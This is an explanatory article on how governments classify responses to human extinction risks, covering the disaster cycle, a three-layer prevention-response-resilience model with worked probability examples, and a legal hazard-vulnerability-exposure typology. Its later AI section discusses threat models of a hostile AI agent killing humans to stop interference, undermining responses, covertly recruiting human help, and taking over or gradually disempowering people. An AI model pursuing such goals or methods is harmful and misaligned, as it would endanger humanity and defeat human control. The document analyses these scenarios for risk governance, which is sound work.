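# Classifying governance responses to human extinction risks

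## What counts as a response to an extinction risk

A governance response to an extinction risk is any law, institution, plan or stockpile that governments use to try to make human extinction less likely. Examples include a treaty banning biological weapons, a telescope survey for asteroids and an emergency grain store. Researchers and officials sort these measures into types, such as prevention, monitoring, preparedness, response and resilience, because a government has to decide how much to spend on each and which of its offices should do the work. Several competing schemes have come from disaster management, law and philosophy, and they use some of the same words in different senses.

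### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

An extinction risk is the chance that a process ends in the death of all humans, either at once or because the survivors fail to recover. Existential risk is broader. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term, included any outcome that permanently and drastically cuts short humanity's potential, even if people live on, as under a permanent worldwide tyranny. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of very large worldwide loss of life, and authors disagree about how large. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) collects the main thresholds: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage (Bostrom and Milan Ćirković), 10% of the world's population (the Global Challenges Foundation), and 25% together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply (Kemp and colleagues).

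These thresholds are far apart. The highest estimate of deaths from the 1918 influenza is 100 million, or 5.4% of everyone then alive. That is ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but little more than half of the foundation's. Sundaram and Mani treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. This works only if a global catastrophe can consist of something other than deaths, because a permanent tyranny that killed few people would not meet the 10% threshold.

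The distinctions matter because they change which measures are worth having. For example, an eruption large enough to cause a volcanic winter would dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. Stored food does nothing to stop the eruption, but it keeps people alive through that winter. How much food a government should store, and where, depends on the outcome it wants to avoid. To keep deaths below 10% of the world's population, the stores would have to feed billions of people through several bad harvests. To avoid extinction, they would only have to keep some scattered communities alive, provided these can farm again afterwards. Someone who worries about existential risk in the full sense would also ask what kind of society the survivors could rebuild, and might spend the next dollar on technical records instead of grain.

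Estimates of a risk's probability also depend on how the risk is defined. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes in the next century at 1 in 10,000. Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, and argue that figures like Ord's lead funders to neglect volcanoes. These figures measure different events, although Sundaram and Mani present the disagreement as one about the size of a single risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports that volcanologists doubt whether a single eruption could kill everyone, and that recent evidence counts against the old idea that the Toba eruption nearly did so 74,000 years ago. Someone could use the 1-in-6 figure to argue for food stores without making any claim about extinction.

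The usual reason for singling out extinction is Derek Parfit's argument that an event that killed 100% of humans would be significantly worse than one that killed 99%. In the policy handbook *How to save the world*, Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues reply that in practice nobody can predict what would turn a catastrophe into extinction. This is a fair warning about forecasts, but it has less force against classifying measures, because a refuge for a few thousand people protects against extinction and hardly changes the death toll, whatever the forecast.

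### The emergency-management cycle

Emergency managers had a classification scheme long before anyone classified measures against extinction. They usually draw it as a circle with four phases, and *Stop going around in circles* (Bosher, Chmutina and Van Niekerk, 2021) gives standard definitions of each. Mitigation limits the harm that a hazard can do, for example through stronger buildings. Preparedness is the knowledge and capacity that governments and communities build up to anticipate and deal with disasters. Response saves lives and meets basic needs just before, during and just after the event. Recovery restores or improves living conditions, and the cycle then returns to mitigation.

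The phases began as a description of how people behave. Coetzee and van Niekerk (2012), in *Tracking the evolution of the disaster management cycle*, trace them to Samuel Prince's 1920 study of Halifax, Canada, where two ships had collided in the harbour and caused a massive explosion. Prince described an emergency period of confusion, a transition in which organised groups such as the army brought relief, and a period of rehabilitation. Later researchers divided the sequence differently (Powell, in 1954, counted eight stages) but still described it as linear, with an end. The earliest circular version that Coetzee and van Niekerk found has six phases and dates from 1975, when planners had begun to see relief alone as a poor use of money because the cost of disasters was rising. TechTarget, a technology trade publisher, credits the familiar four phases to the National Governors' Association's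 *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979), a guide for US state governors.

There is no fully settled list of emergency management phases. FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, puts mitigation at the centre of its circular diagram because communities can do it at any point, while its training page *Five Key Areas of Emergency Management* lists prevention and protection separately. According to the textbook chapter *Mitigation, Prevention, and Preparedness*, prevention hardly applies to most natural disasters, and its inclusion as a separate phase in a US national plan made people ask whether the plan was really about terrorism.

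Bosher and colleagues criticise the disaster cycle for starting and ending in disaster, as though all the work in between led only to the next one. For floods this is mostly a flaw in the diagram. The problem is more serious for extinction, because humanity cannot learn from an earlier extinction or call on neighbours for help, as a city can after a flood.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a sequence of prevention, response and resilience, but define the last two differently from the United Nations. The UN uses "response" for emergency services and public assistance during and immediately after a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues extend it to any step that may keep a catastrophe from growing to global scale, including advance work that others would call mitigation. The UN uses "resilience" for the ability of any community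 or system to withstand hazards and recover from them. In the article, it usually means humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe and survive in the long term. A country with sound hospitals and a sturdy power grid may therefore be resilient by the UN's definition but add rather little to resilience as the article uses the term.

"Mitigation" causes more confusion than either. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Definition* describes it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, and notes that climate policy uses the word for reducing greenhouse gas emissions, which are the cause of the problem. A disaster manager would therefore call a sea wall mitigation, while a climate negotiator would call it adaptation. Emergency managers also use the word inconsistently. A table in *Co-creation of improved quality in disaster response and recovery* lists under mitigation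 both measures that prevent an emergency and measures that reduce unavoidable damage.

The ambiguity has carried over to AI. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a letter with the words "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A signatory could have meant that nobody should build dangerous systems or that societies should build defences against them, and those aims call for different laws.

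### Sorting risks and sorting responses

Writers on this subject often run together two tasks: sorting the risks, and sorting what people can do about them.

Risks can be sorted in several ways. ÓhÉigeartaigh sorts them by cause, separating exogenous threats such as asteroids, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, from endogenous ones such as nuclear war. Bostrom sorts them by outcome, using "bangs" for sudden extinction and "whimpers" for a slow loss of what people value. Avin and colleagues sort them by which critical system fails, how the damage spreads, and why prevention or mitigation fails. Under their approach, an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption and a nuclear war can belong to the same group, because each can block sunlight and so disrupt food production.

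Responses to an extinction risk can be classified by when they act (before the catastrophe starts, while it spreads, or afterwards), what they act on (the hazard itself, a weakness in society, or people's contact with the hazard), and who carries them out. A laboratory, a health ministry and a treaty body might all work against the same virus, but with quite different powers.

Knowing how a risk is classified is not enough to classify a response to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count a naturally occurring pandemic as a natural risk, whereas ÓhÉigeartaigh counts it as endogenous because human contact spreads the disease, but a vaccine works equally well under either classification. Conversely, a natural and an engineered pandemic might spread in the same way and affect the same systems, yet a ban on weapons research would do nothing about a virus that jumped from an animal. Part of the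 confusion arises because some scholars classify risks with responses already in mind. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, for instance, chose their classes by asking at which points people could intervene.

### What a classification is for

The most direct use of such a classification is to divide a budget. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Once it has struck, there may be little anyone can do to stop the damage from becoming global, so they would fund deflection beforehand and secure food supplies for afterwards. A planner who compared these projects only by how many lives each might save could easily fund just one and overlook the chance that it fails.

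Officials also need to distinguish types of response in order to write mandates. Regulating virology laboratories, for example, requires different powers and resources from relief and recovery, and the two fall to different agencies. In practice, as Sundaram and Mani observe, governance mostly addresses one hazard at a time. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits the development and use of biological weapons, even for a small attack, while individual states are largely responsible for pandemic preparedness plans.

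That arrangement leaves gaps, and a classification can also help find them. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Kemp and Rhodes mapped international governance for both hazards and vulnerabilities. They found that international law covers several of the hazards, though usually inadequately and often without clear means of enforcement. Coverage is even patchier for the underlying drivers and vulnerabilities through which a hazard often grows into a catastrophe. A grid with hazards down the side and types of response along the top would show these gaps as partly filled cells, whereas a plain list of hazards would hide them.

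Having a measure in every category does not guarantee safety, however. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that scholars recommend measures that do more harm than good, which can happen with any type of measure.

### The measures against one pandemic

Suppose that a terrorist group engineers a virus and releases it. Governments could have taken, or could still take, measures of every type.

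| Type | What it does | Example against the virus | Who might carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Makes it less likely that the catastrophe starts | Restrict access to dangerous biological information | Legislators, laboratories, publishers |
| Monitoring | Finds and reports the danger so that someone can act | Test samples from patients with unusual infections | Hospitals, public health agencies |
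| Preparedness | Puts plans, powers and staff in place beforehand | Keep trained teams and rehearse an outbreak plan | Health ministries, emergency agencies |
| Response | Stops a catastrophe under way from growing | Restrict travel and treat the sick | Governments, health services |
| Resilience | Lets people survive, keep working and recover | Maintain isolated, self-sufficient refuges | Governments, remote communities |

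Some measures fit in more than one row. Vaccines, for example, count as preparedness when they are researched before an outbreak and as response when they are given during one. The four-phase table in *Co-creation of improved quality in disaster response and recovery* lists stored food under preparedness, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count people with several years' supply as part of humanity's resilience. Measures in one row can also affect those in another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that traffic restrictions might slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment that would make it non-fatal.

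The value of each row depends on the virus. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios for civilisational collapse from work by Gopal and colleagues. In the "wildfire" scenario, a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement, so stocks and backup services matter a great deal. In the "stealth" scenario, the agent has a long incubation time and reaches most of humanity before anyone falls ill, so travel restrictions come too late and almost everything depends on monitoring. The refuges are meant for the most extreme engineered cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows a plausible path from a natural pandemic alone to extinction.

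Advanced AI is a newer subject for this kind of planning, although a 2022 US act on global catastrophic risk already listed threats from emerging technologies among its examples. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risks 2026* lists AI in military decision-making as one of five risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction and near-Earth asteroids. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's (2026) summary, the report's main concern is that global governance is less and less able to manage threats across borders. ÓhÉigeartaigh links extinction most directly to a different AI scenario, in which people build a system with superhuman planning ability and then lose control of it.

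## Three layers of defence against extinction

Most disasters, however bad, pose essentially no risk of killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain this with three barriers that a harmful process would have to get past. First, people avoid and discourage activities that hurt them, so most harmful processes either never start or remain small. Second, if one causes great damage, people usually cooperate to limit it. Third, people are scattered over the planet, some out of contact for months at a time, so even if a catastrophe killed most of humanity, a few might survive and rebuild.

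These barriers are prevention, response and resilience. Each corresponds to one step towards extinction: a catastrophe starts, it grows into a global one that might threaten the future of civilisation, and the last survivors die. The authors accept that the boundaries are blurred and that one measure may help at several stages, but they think most measures help mainly at one.

For each layer they ask why a risk might get through. Every risk therefore receives three labels: how it starts, how it grows and how it reaches everyone. (Avin and colleagues' scheme is much finer, with 45 critical systems alone.)

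### How a risk starts

No one causes a natural risk, such as an asteroid. The authors sort all other risks by how many people it takes to cause the harm, and by what those people know and intend.

| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people involved | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| Many people involved | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

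The line between "few" and "many" is somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people. The authors think its exact position hardly matters, because most plausible risks would take either far fewer people to cause (a company or a military unit) or far more (the population of a major power). A risk's classification can also change as people learn more about it. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk for the decades when nobody knew that it changed the climate. It is closer to a commons risk now that countries know and fail to act together, though it could still be partly latent if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

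The labels are useful because different kinds of risk need different responses. Natural risks call for research to find the hazards and, eventually, ways to make them rarer, such as deflecting asteroids. Nobody can design a specific safeguard against an unseen or latent risk, so these risks call for institutional measures: rules for managing risk wherever people do plausibly dangerous work, regular scanning for new threats, and channels for warning decision-makers. Accidents allow more specific measures. Engineers can build systems that fail safely, legislators can require good practice or insurance by law, and society can sometimes replace an accident-prone technology with a safer one.

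The authors recommend combating extremism to counter malicious risks. Commons and conflict risks are both failures of coordination, so the remedy is national or international cooperation, possibly with a stronger political voice for future generations. The authors also point out that if the law treats creating or hiding a catastrophic risk as a serious wrong, people have a reason to avoid such risks, but also a reason to conceal any they have already created.

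All this is advice about which policies would work if governments adopted them. The authors do not address how to get governments to adopt them when each would rather leave the cost to others.

### How a catastrophe grows

The growth labels depend on how much damage has occurred by the time anyone can react, and on how the remaining damage unfolds. An asteroid impact counts as a large risk because its effects are global almost at once. For large risks, the authors emphasise prevention, resilience, and advance mitigation.

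A leverage risk starts small and grows in one or a few big steps. In a nuclear war, for example, a few people at the top of a chain of command can set off the destruction of whole countries. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step can be enough, so the authors advise finding the leverage points in advance and concentrating on them. They think such points are more common in technology and society than in nature, because people design many systems to concentrate power or control.

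A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. This usually leaves more time to respond, but an early response may achieve far more than a late one if the damage grows exponentially. Governments should therefore detect damage early and keep response teams and plans permanently ready so they can act quickly. They should also make sure that the cascade cannot disable the response, for example by keeping printed copies of plans for a power cut.

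Some cascades are harder to stop because they break down communication and trust, stay hidden for a long time, or move faster than people can react. The paper's example of extreme speed is a sudden price swing driven by trading algorithms. This is a doubtful example of a cascade, since the paper also cites later work that found that a single large order dominates most of these "mini flash crashes".

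### How a catastrophe reaches everyone

A global catastrophe can cause extinction directly, by killing everyone, or indirectly, by leaving survivors who cannot sustain a population. The direct routes differ in how the harm reaches people. A ubiquity risk, such as a deadly gamma-ray burst, is present everywhere people could live. A vector risk travels with people, as a disease does, and to cause extinction it would have to reach even submarine crews and isolated peoples. In an agency risk, someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone.

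The indirect routes are slower. A habitat risk ruins the environment, for instance by blocking sunlight until no crops grow. A capability risk removes an ability that society needs to survive, and extinction might then take hundreds or thousands of years. The main example is a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, leaving them to be killed by a later disaster they could otherwise have avoided. Nobody knows how likely a permanent collapse is. If societies rarely recover, spending on resilience is especially valuable. If they nearly always do, planners should concentrate on risks that could overcome resilience in some other way.

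The distinction between direct and indirect risks is less clear in extreme cases. A catastrophe that killed 99.9999% of people would leave about 8,000 alive, so it would technically be an indirect risk. But anything that kills so many must have a way of reaching almost everyone, so the authors would analyse it as a direct risk too.

The advice for this layer is less complete than for the others. Settlements on other planets might one day protect against ubiquity risks, though some scholars argue that expanding into space would create new dangers. Shelters could help against vector and habitat risks. For vector and agency risks, the paper suggests measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down.

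They apply the full scheme to five cases:

| Case | How it starts | How it grows | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm triggers nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
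| An AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear cases show why a single label such as "nuclear war" is too coarse. Better early-warning systems would help with the false alarm but do little about the escalating war. Food that grows without much sunlight would help people survive a nuclear winter, whereas survivors of a collapse might benefit more from knowing how to rebuild industry.

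### The probability of getting past all three layers

The layers also give a simple formula. Take one risk and one period, for example everything up to 2100. Extinction cannot happen without a global catastrophe, and a global catastrophe cannot happen without a catastrophe. The ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities then gives the probability of extinction, p:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Given a catastrophe, g is the probability that it becomes global, and given a global catastrophe, e is the probability that it ends in extinction. Because g and e are conditional, the formula does not assume that the layers are independent. It allows for the possibility that a catastrophe that overwhelms every response is also unusually hard to survive.

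Suppose, purely for illustration, that c = 0.10, g = 0.50 and e = 0.20. Then p is 0.01, or 1%. Halving any one of the factors halves p to 0.5%. Cutting the same absolute amount from each has very different effects, because the other two factors scale it down:

| Cut of 0.05 | Calculation | Fall in p |
|---|---|---|
| c, from 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.5 percentage points |
| e, from 0.20 to 0.15 | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.25 percentage points |
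| g, from 0.50 to 0.45 | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.1 percentage points |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative changes and ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money available. They add that a factor close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a small one. They therefore make an exception for a large asteroid. Because g is close to 1 in that case, they regard spending on response as futile and would fund only prevention and resilience.

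This exception partly conflicts with their earlier advice. They count advance mitigation as part of the response layer and recommend it particularly for large risks, so response to an asteroid cannot be entirely futile. More generally, a factor can be near 1 either because nothing would help or because nobody has tried yet. In the second case the first halving might be easy, but a planner cannot tell from the size of the factor alone which case applies.

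Their best-known recommendation, which they call defence in depth, is to spread a budget over all three layers. The case for spreading depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in a layer costs more than the last. The multiplication alone does not support it. If every halving of c cost 10 million dollars, no matter how many came before, and halvings of g and e always cost more, the planner should put everything into prevention.

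Suppose instead that the first halving costs $10 million for prevention, $30 million for resilience and $50 million for response, and that each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A planner who always buys the cheapest halving will spend the first $30 million on prevention, the next $30 million on resilience and the next $40 million on prevention again. The planner will fund response only when the total reaches $150 million, so funding all three layers would be a mistake for someone with $100 million. The authors say more generally that defence in depth tends to be optimal only for those with a relatively large total budget.

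The formula covers only extinction. Most of the catastrophes that prevention and response might stop would kill many people without threatening the species, so a government that also wants to avoid those deaths should give prevention and response more weight than the formula does.

### Interactions and underlying risk factors

The paper acknowledges that its analysis does not cover how to divide money between different risks, such as asteroids and pandemics. The formula extends easily to several risks, with separate values of c, g and e for each, but anyone using it would have to know how every factor changes with spending.

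They also leave out interactions. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a cure, but they might also hinder terrorists. Measures can conflict within a single layer as well. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions would withstand different global catastrophes, finds that nowhere on Earth is resilient to all of them. The features that help most often are isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation, but many of these are in tension with each other. Australia does well against the widest range of catastrophes, but even it would depend on continued trade and international cooperation.

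Some conditions cannot cause extinction themselves but make many risks worse at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these underlying risk factors. A regional war, for example, may never become global but can still damage the cooperation that many defences depend on. If such a war raised c, g and e by a fifth each, the 1% risk in the example above would rise to about 1.7%, and other risks might rise similarly at the same time.

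Their clearest illustration is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, which became so congested that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Neither the attack nor the congestion would have destroyed the planes by itself, but together they removed the safeguard that kept the planes apart. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone.

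Risk factors can also build up slowly, as when countries specialise and come to depend on each other for essential goods. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues for dealing with lesser threats, because a civilisation that avoids or handles nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage well will have more resources and better institutions when it faces a threat that could cause human extinction. This is plausible, but it does not settle how to spend additional money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is best to work on single risks, classes of risk or the underlying factors.

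### A hostile AI agent

The authors called the AI case in their table "unseen" because nobody then knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. They classed it as a "leverage" risk because they assumed a single improvement to an algorithm would set it off, but allowed that it might instead be "rapidly cascading".

The label "unseen" is out of date for AI risk, because it depends on what the people doing the risky work know, and leading technologists had signed a public statement about extinction from AI by 2023. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) set out the fears for general readers. It cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but also described recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Under the classification, a harm that developers foresee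 but do not intend is an accident risk. The advice therefore changes from scanning for unknown threats to safe design, insurance, binding law and possibly giving up the technology.

Even "accident" leaves out the coordination problem that arises when several companies each know the danger but carry on because the others would. Commons risks involve the same problem, but the authors reserve that label for harms that take very many people to cause, and a race between a few companies might take only a few thousand.

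"Defence in depth" also has a narrower meaning in AI safety, which is easy to confuse with the three layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term for several independent, overlapping safeguards, so that if one fails the others still work, as with vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. Its examples for AI include controls on training data. The report recommends this approach but warns that it is unlikely to be enough alone. A developer could apply ten such safeguards to each model, and all ten could still belong to the prevention layer.

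A hostile agent would make the other two layers much less useful. It could obstruct a response while people were organising it, and the authors note that it might anticipate plans for survival and act against them. If c stays at 0.10, as in the earlier example, but g and e both rise to 0.95, the probability of extinction is about 9%, almost as high as the probability of a catastrophe. Cutting 0.05 from c would then lower the probability of extinction by 4.5 percentage points, while cutting 0.05 from g or e would lower it by just under half a point. Under the authors' rule, nearly all the money should then go to prevention. They name only the asteroid as an exception to spreading the budget, but a sufficiently capable AI agent would be a stronger exception because it would weaken two layers instead of one.

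Whether e would be close to 1 is disputed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, describes his team's study of whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team did not consider whether an AI would try. They concluded that even using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species.

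Other routes looked more dangerous. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, though the AI would still have to get at communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. In every case the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help without being discovered, and the ability to keep operating once there were no people to support it. The last is the most relevant to resilience, because an AI that depended on human technicians and power stations would damage itself by destroying society, and might never be able to hunt down the survivors.

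The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that a takeover need not begin with mass killing. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, roughly 0.01%. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

Vermeer assumes that the AI attacks a world still able to defend itself, while the Observatory assumes that the AI has already won. If it has, shelters and food stores would make little difference, because the survivors could not outlast an opponent with unlimited time, and e depends mostly on whether the AI's goals lead it to kill people. The Dutch comparison shows that a population can lose control after few deaths, but the great majority of the Dutch survived the occupation. The Observatory has a good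 case that g could be high without a huge death toll, but a much weaker one that e must then be close to 1.

Nobody knows how capable such an agent would be, so a planner has to consider strong and weak ones together. Suppose c is 0.10 and, in half of the catastrophes, nothing could stop the agent, so g and e are both 1. In the other half, suppose g is 0.30 and e is 0.20. The overall probability of extinction is then 5.3%. Halving e for the weak agents lowers that probability only to 5.15%, because the strong agents account for 5 of the 5.3 percentage points.

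Turning strong cases into weak ones would be far more useful. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that hardening infrastructure in advance could make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible. If this moved half of the strong cases into the weak group, the probability would fall to about 3%. Prevention would still deserve most of the money if such hardening proved difficult, but physics does not fix g for AI the way it does for an asteroid.

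### Existential outcomes without a catastrophe

Extinction is the only outcome in the three-layer formula. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, count two more: an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over their future. Their equation for existential risk from AI is

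P(existential outcome) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

where p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens. They offer no numerical estimates and present the equation as a way of keeping account of the possibilities.

The first part resembles the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Since the catastrophe is already civilisation-scale, p_cat roughly corresponds to c × g, which combines prevention and response. The factor 1 − Q_cat replaces e, but it also includes cases where people survive and never regain control over their future. In the first worked example, c × g was 0.05 and e was 0.20, which gave a 1% risk of extinction. If people never regain control in half of the cases where they survive, Q_cat is 0.40, and the risk of an existential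 outcome through a catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%.

The second part of the equation has no equivalent in the three-layer scheme. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions might hand more and more decisions to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until people no longer had the knowledge or the practical means to take them back. Emergency services would have no disaster to respond to, and food reserves would not help. The protective measures they suggest, such as retaining human expertise and keeping workable alternatives to AI systems, may have to start well before any crisis. In the three-layer scheme, all of these would count as prevention.

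Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly considered only extinction, so leaving out disempowerment is a choice of scope rather than an error. Their formula is still hard to apply to slow processes. One of their examples of a capability risk is a social structure that stops people from adapting to new circumstances and eventually leads to extinction. It is hard to say when in such a decline the global catastrophe occurs, and therefore what g would measure.

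Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that judging measures by Q_cat alone can mislead, and the same is true of e. Imagine a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up of an 8% chance of a catastrophe humanity would recover from and a 2% chance of one it would not. Q_cat is 0.80. A new safeguard then cuts the recoverable risk to 3% and the unrecoverable risk to 1%. This halves the existential risk, but Q_cat falls to 0.75 because the safeguard cut the recoverable risk by a larger proportion. A planner who looked only at the chance of recovery after a catastrophe would conclude that the safeguard had made things worse.

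## Hazard, vulnerability and exposure in a typology by legal scholars

Slow declines, which the three-layer formula handles badly, are the main concern of Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018. They argue that civilisation could fail slowly, through many unremarkable weaknesses, and that law has much to offer because so many of these weaknesses are social. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

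Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the external source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between the hazard and the vulnerability. In the typology's example, a major earthquake is a risk only if buildings or institutions can fail when the ground shakes and are in an earthquake zone. Nobody can stop the earthquake, but a building code reduces vulnerability, and a planning law that keeps housing away from the fault reduces exposure.

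Liu and colleagues argue that most research on existential risk concentrates on hazards and ways to stop each one, which narrows the choice of laws and policies. This focus also tempts politicians to adopt technical fixes, such as more vaccine production or subsidies for AI safety research, as symbolic gestures and avoid more costly reforms. Liu and colleagues accept that some hazards could cause extinction by themselves, but they deny that extinction requires such a hazard, because historical collapses suggest that a small shock can bring down a fragile society.

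Later work on volcanoes partly supports them. Sundaram and Mani describe a study that used the idea of existential vulnerability to find "pinch points", where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems converge near volcanoes. Even a moderate eruption at one of these could have worldwide effects, and someone who ranked volcanoes only by size would miss that risk. The study is good evidence about global disruption, but disruption such as severed cables falls far short of extinction.

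### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about and match three of the four kinds to ideas that lawyers use to assign responsibility.

| Kind | Source of the weakness | Legal idea | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human existence itself | None | People need steady supplies of food, water and air |
| Passive | Nobody has put a defence in place | Omission | There is no warning system for supervolcanoes |
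| Active | People act without enough care | Negligence | Computer chips in use worldwide have security flaws |
| Intentional | Someone keeps the weakness for a purpose | Intention | Intelligence agencies keep quiet about software flaws so that they can exploit them |

They further divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. Among the active vulnerabilities, a power grid so centralised that a solar flare could disable it is built, perverse incentives that stop governments from cooperating against a known risk are institutional, and a distrust of the authorities that undermines disaster relief is cultural. Passive vulnerabilities include the lack of an asteroid defence, the lack of public money for refuges, and a public that dismisses disaster scenarios as science fiction.

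The typology applies the legal labels of omission, negligence and intention loosely. A court hearing a negligence claim asks who owed a duty of care and to whom, but the typology often doesn't identify these parties. For example, it counts greeting customs that spread disease as an active vulnerability, and therefore as negligence, although no one is responsible for the custom of shaking hands. The paper also acknowledges that the line between passive and active is thin for institutions. The labels can still help someone drafting a law, because an omission suggests a duty to act, negligence a standard of care, and intention a prohibition.

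Law can do very little about ontological vulnerabilities, since legislation can't change physics or biology. Liu and colleagues say that governance becomes more relevant as one moves from passive to active to intentional vulnerabilities. This conflicts with their later suggestion to set aside both ontological and intentional vulnerabilities so that limited resources can go to "the most tractable areas".

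Their example of nuclear forces helps to explain why. The United States centralises launch authority, uses early-warning systems that can give false alarms, and plans to be able to fire on warning of an attack. The government could end this policy without new technology, but keeps it because it believes that readiness deters attack. The theorist Kenneth Boulding argued that weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. The legal remedy for an intentional vulnerability may therefore be simple to write, but the only body able to adopt it is often the one that wants the vulnerability. Passive and active vulnerabilities can be easier to reduce in practice, even though their causes are more complex.

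### Four kinds of exposure

The kinds of exposure parallel the kinds of vulnerability. Ontological exposure comes from living on a planet that has supervolcanoes and can be hit by asteroids. Indirect exposure, the counterpart of passive vulnerability, is a side effect of arrangements, such as unsustainable fishing, that people made for other reasons. Direct exposure results more immediately from human actions, such as sending messages into space that might reach hostile aliens. Intentional exposure includes the nuclear and biological weapons that states keep as deterrents. The typology also separates the exposure of society from that of the natural environment on which society depends.

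The distinction between direct and indirect exposure is hard to apply. The typology classifies overfishing as indirect and deforestation as direct, and it is difficult to see why the two should differ.

Their best illustration is New Orleans, which lies between a lake and the Gulf of Mexico. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some people argued for abandoning the city permanently. The US government instead spent billions of dollars rebuilding it and gave residents incentives to return, although it knew that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. They point out that societies often choose exposure for the sake of history, identity or income, and they do not criticise people who live in such places. A law that reduces exposure will therefore often take away something that people value, which a law against a hazard such as an engineered virus seldom does.

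### Adaptation alongside mitigation

Liu and colleagues use "mitigation" to mean reducing or averting a hazard, much as climate negotiators do, so it is close to prevention. Adaptation means making people and institutions less susceptible to harm. If vulnerability is treated as a source of risk in its own right, governments can start adapting before any catastrophe, while other people work on the hazards. Adaptation would seem pointless if the only risks worth considering were hazards that would kill everyone regardless.

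The legal scholars go further and suggest that adaptation may be preferable to mitigation, because structural vulnerabilities are complex and work on them can begin now. Neither reason is convincing, since work on hazards can also begin now and complexity makes adaptation harder too. Showing that adaptation and mitigation can proceed side by side is not enough, because they compete for money and officials' attention.

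The scholars argue more convincingly elsewhere that better governance would be useful in general as well as protect against extinction. A government that strengthens its public institutions benefits even if no existential threat ever appears, whereas an asteroid deflection system has few other uses.

Measures of either type can also backfire. The scholars call this "iatrogenesis", a medical term for harm caused by the healer. In their example, surveillance systems that use AI might catch a group engineering a pandemic, but they could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or weaken deterrence by revealing nuclear forces that had been safe from attack.

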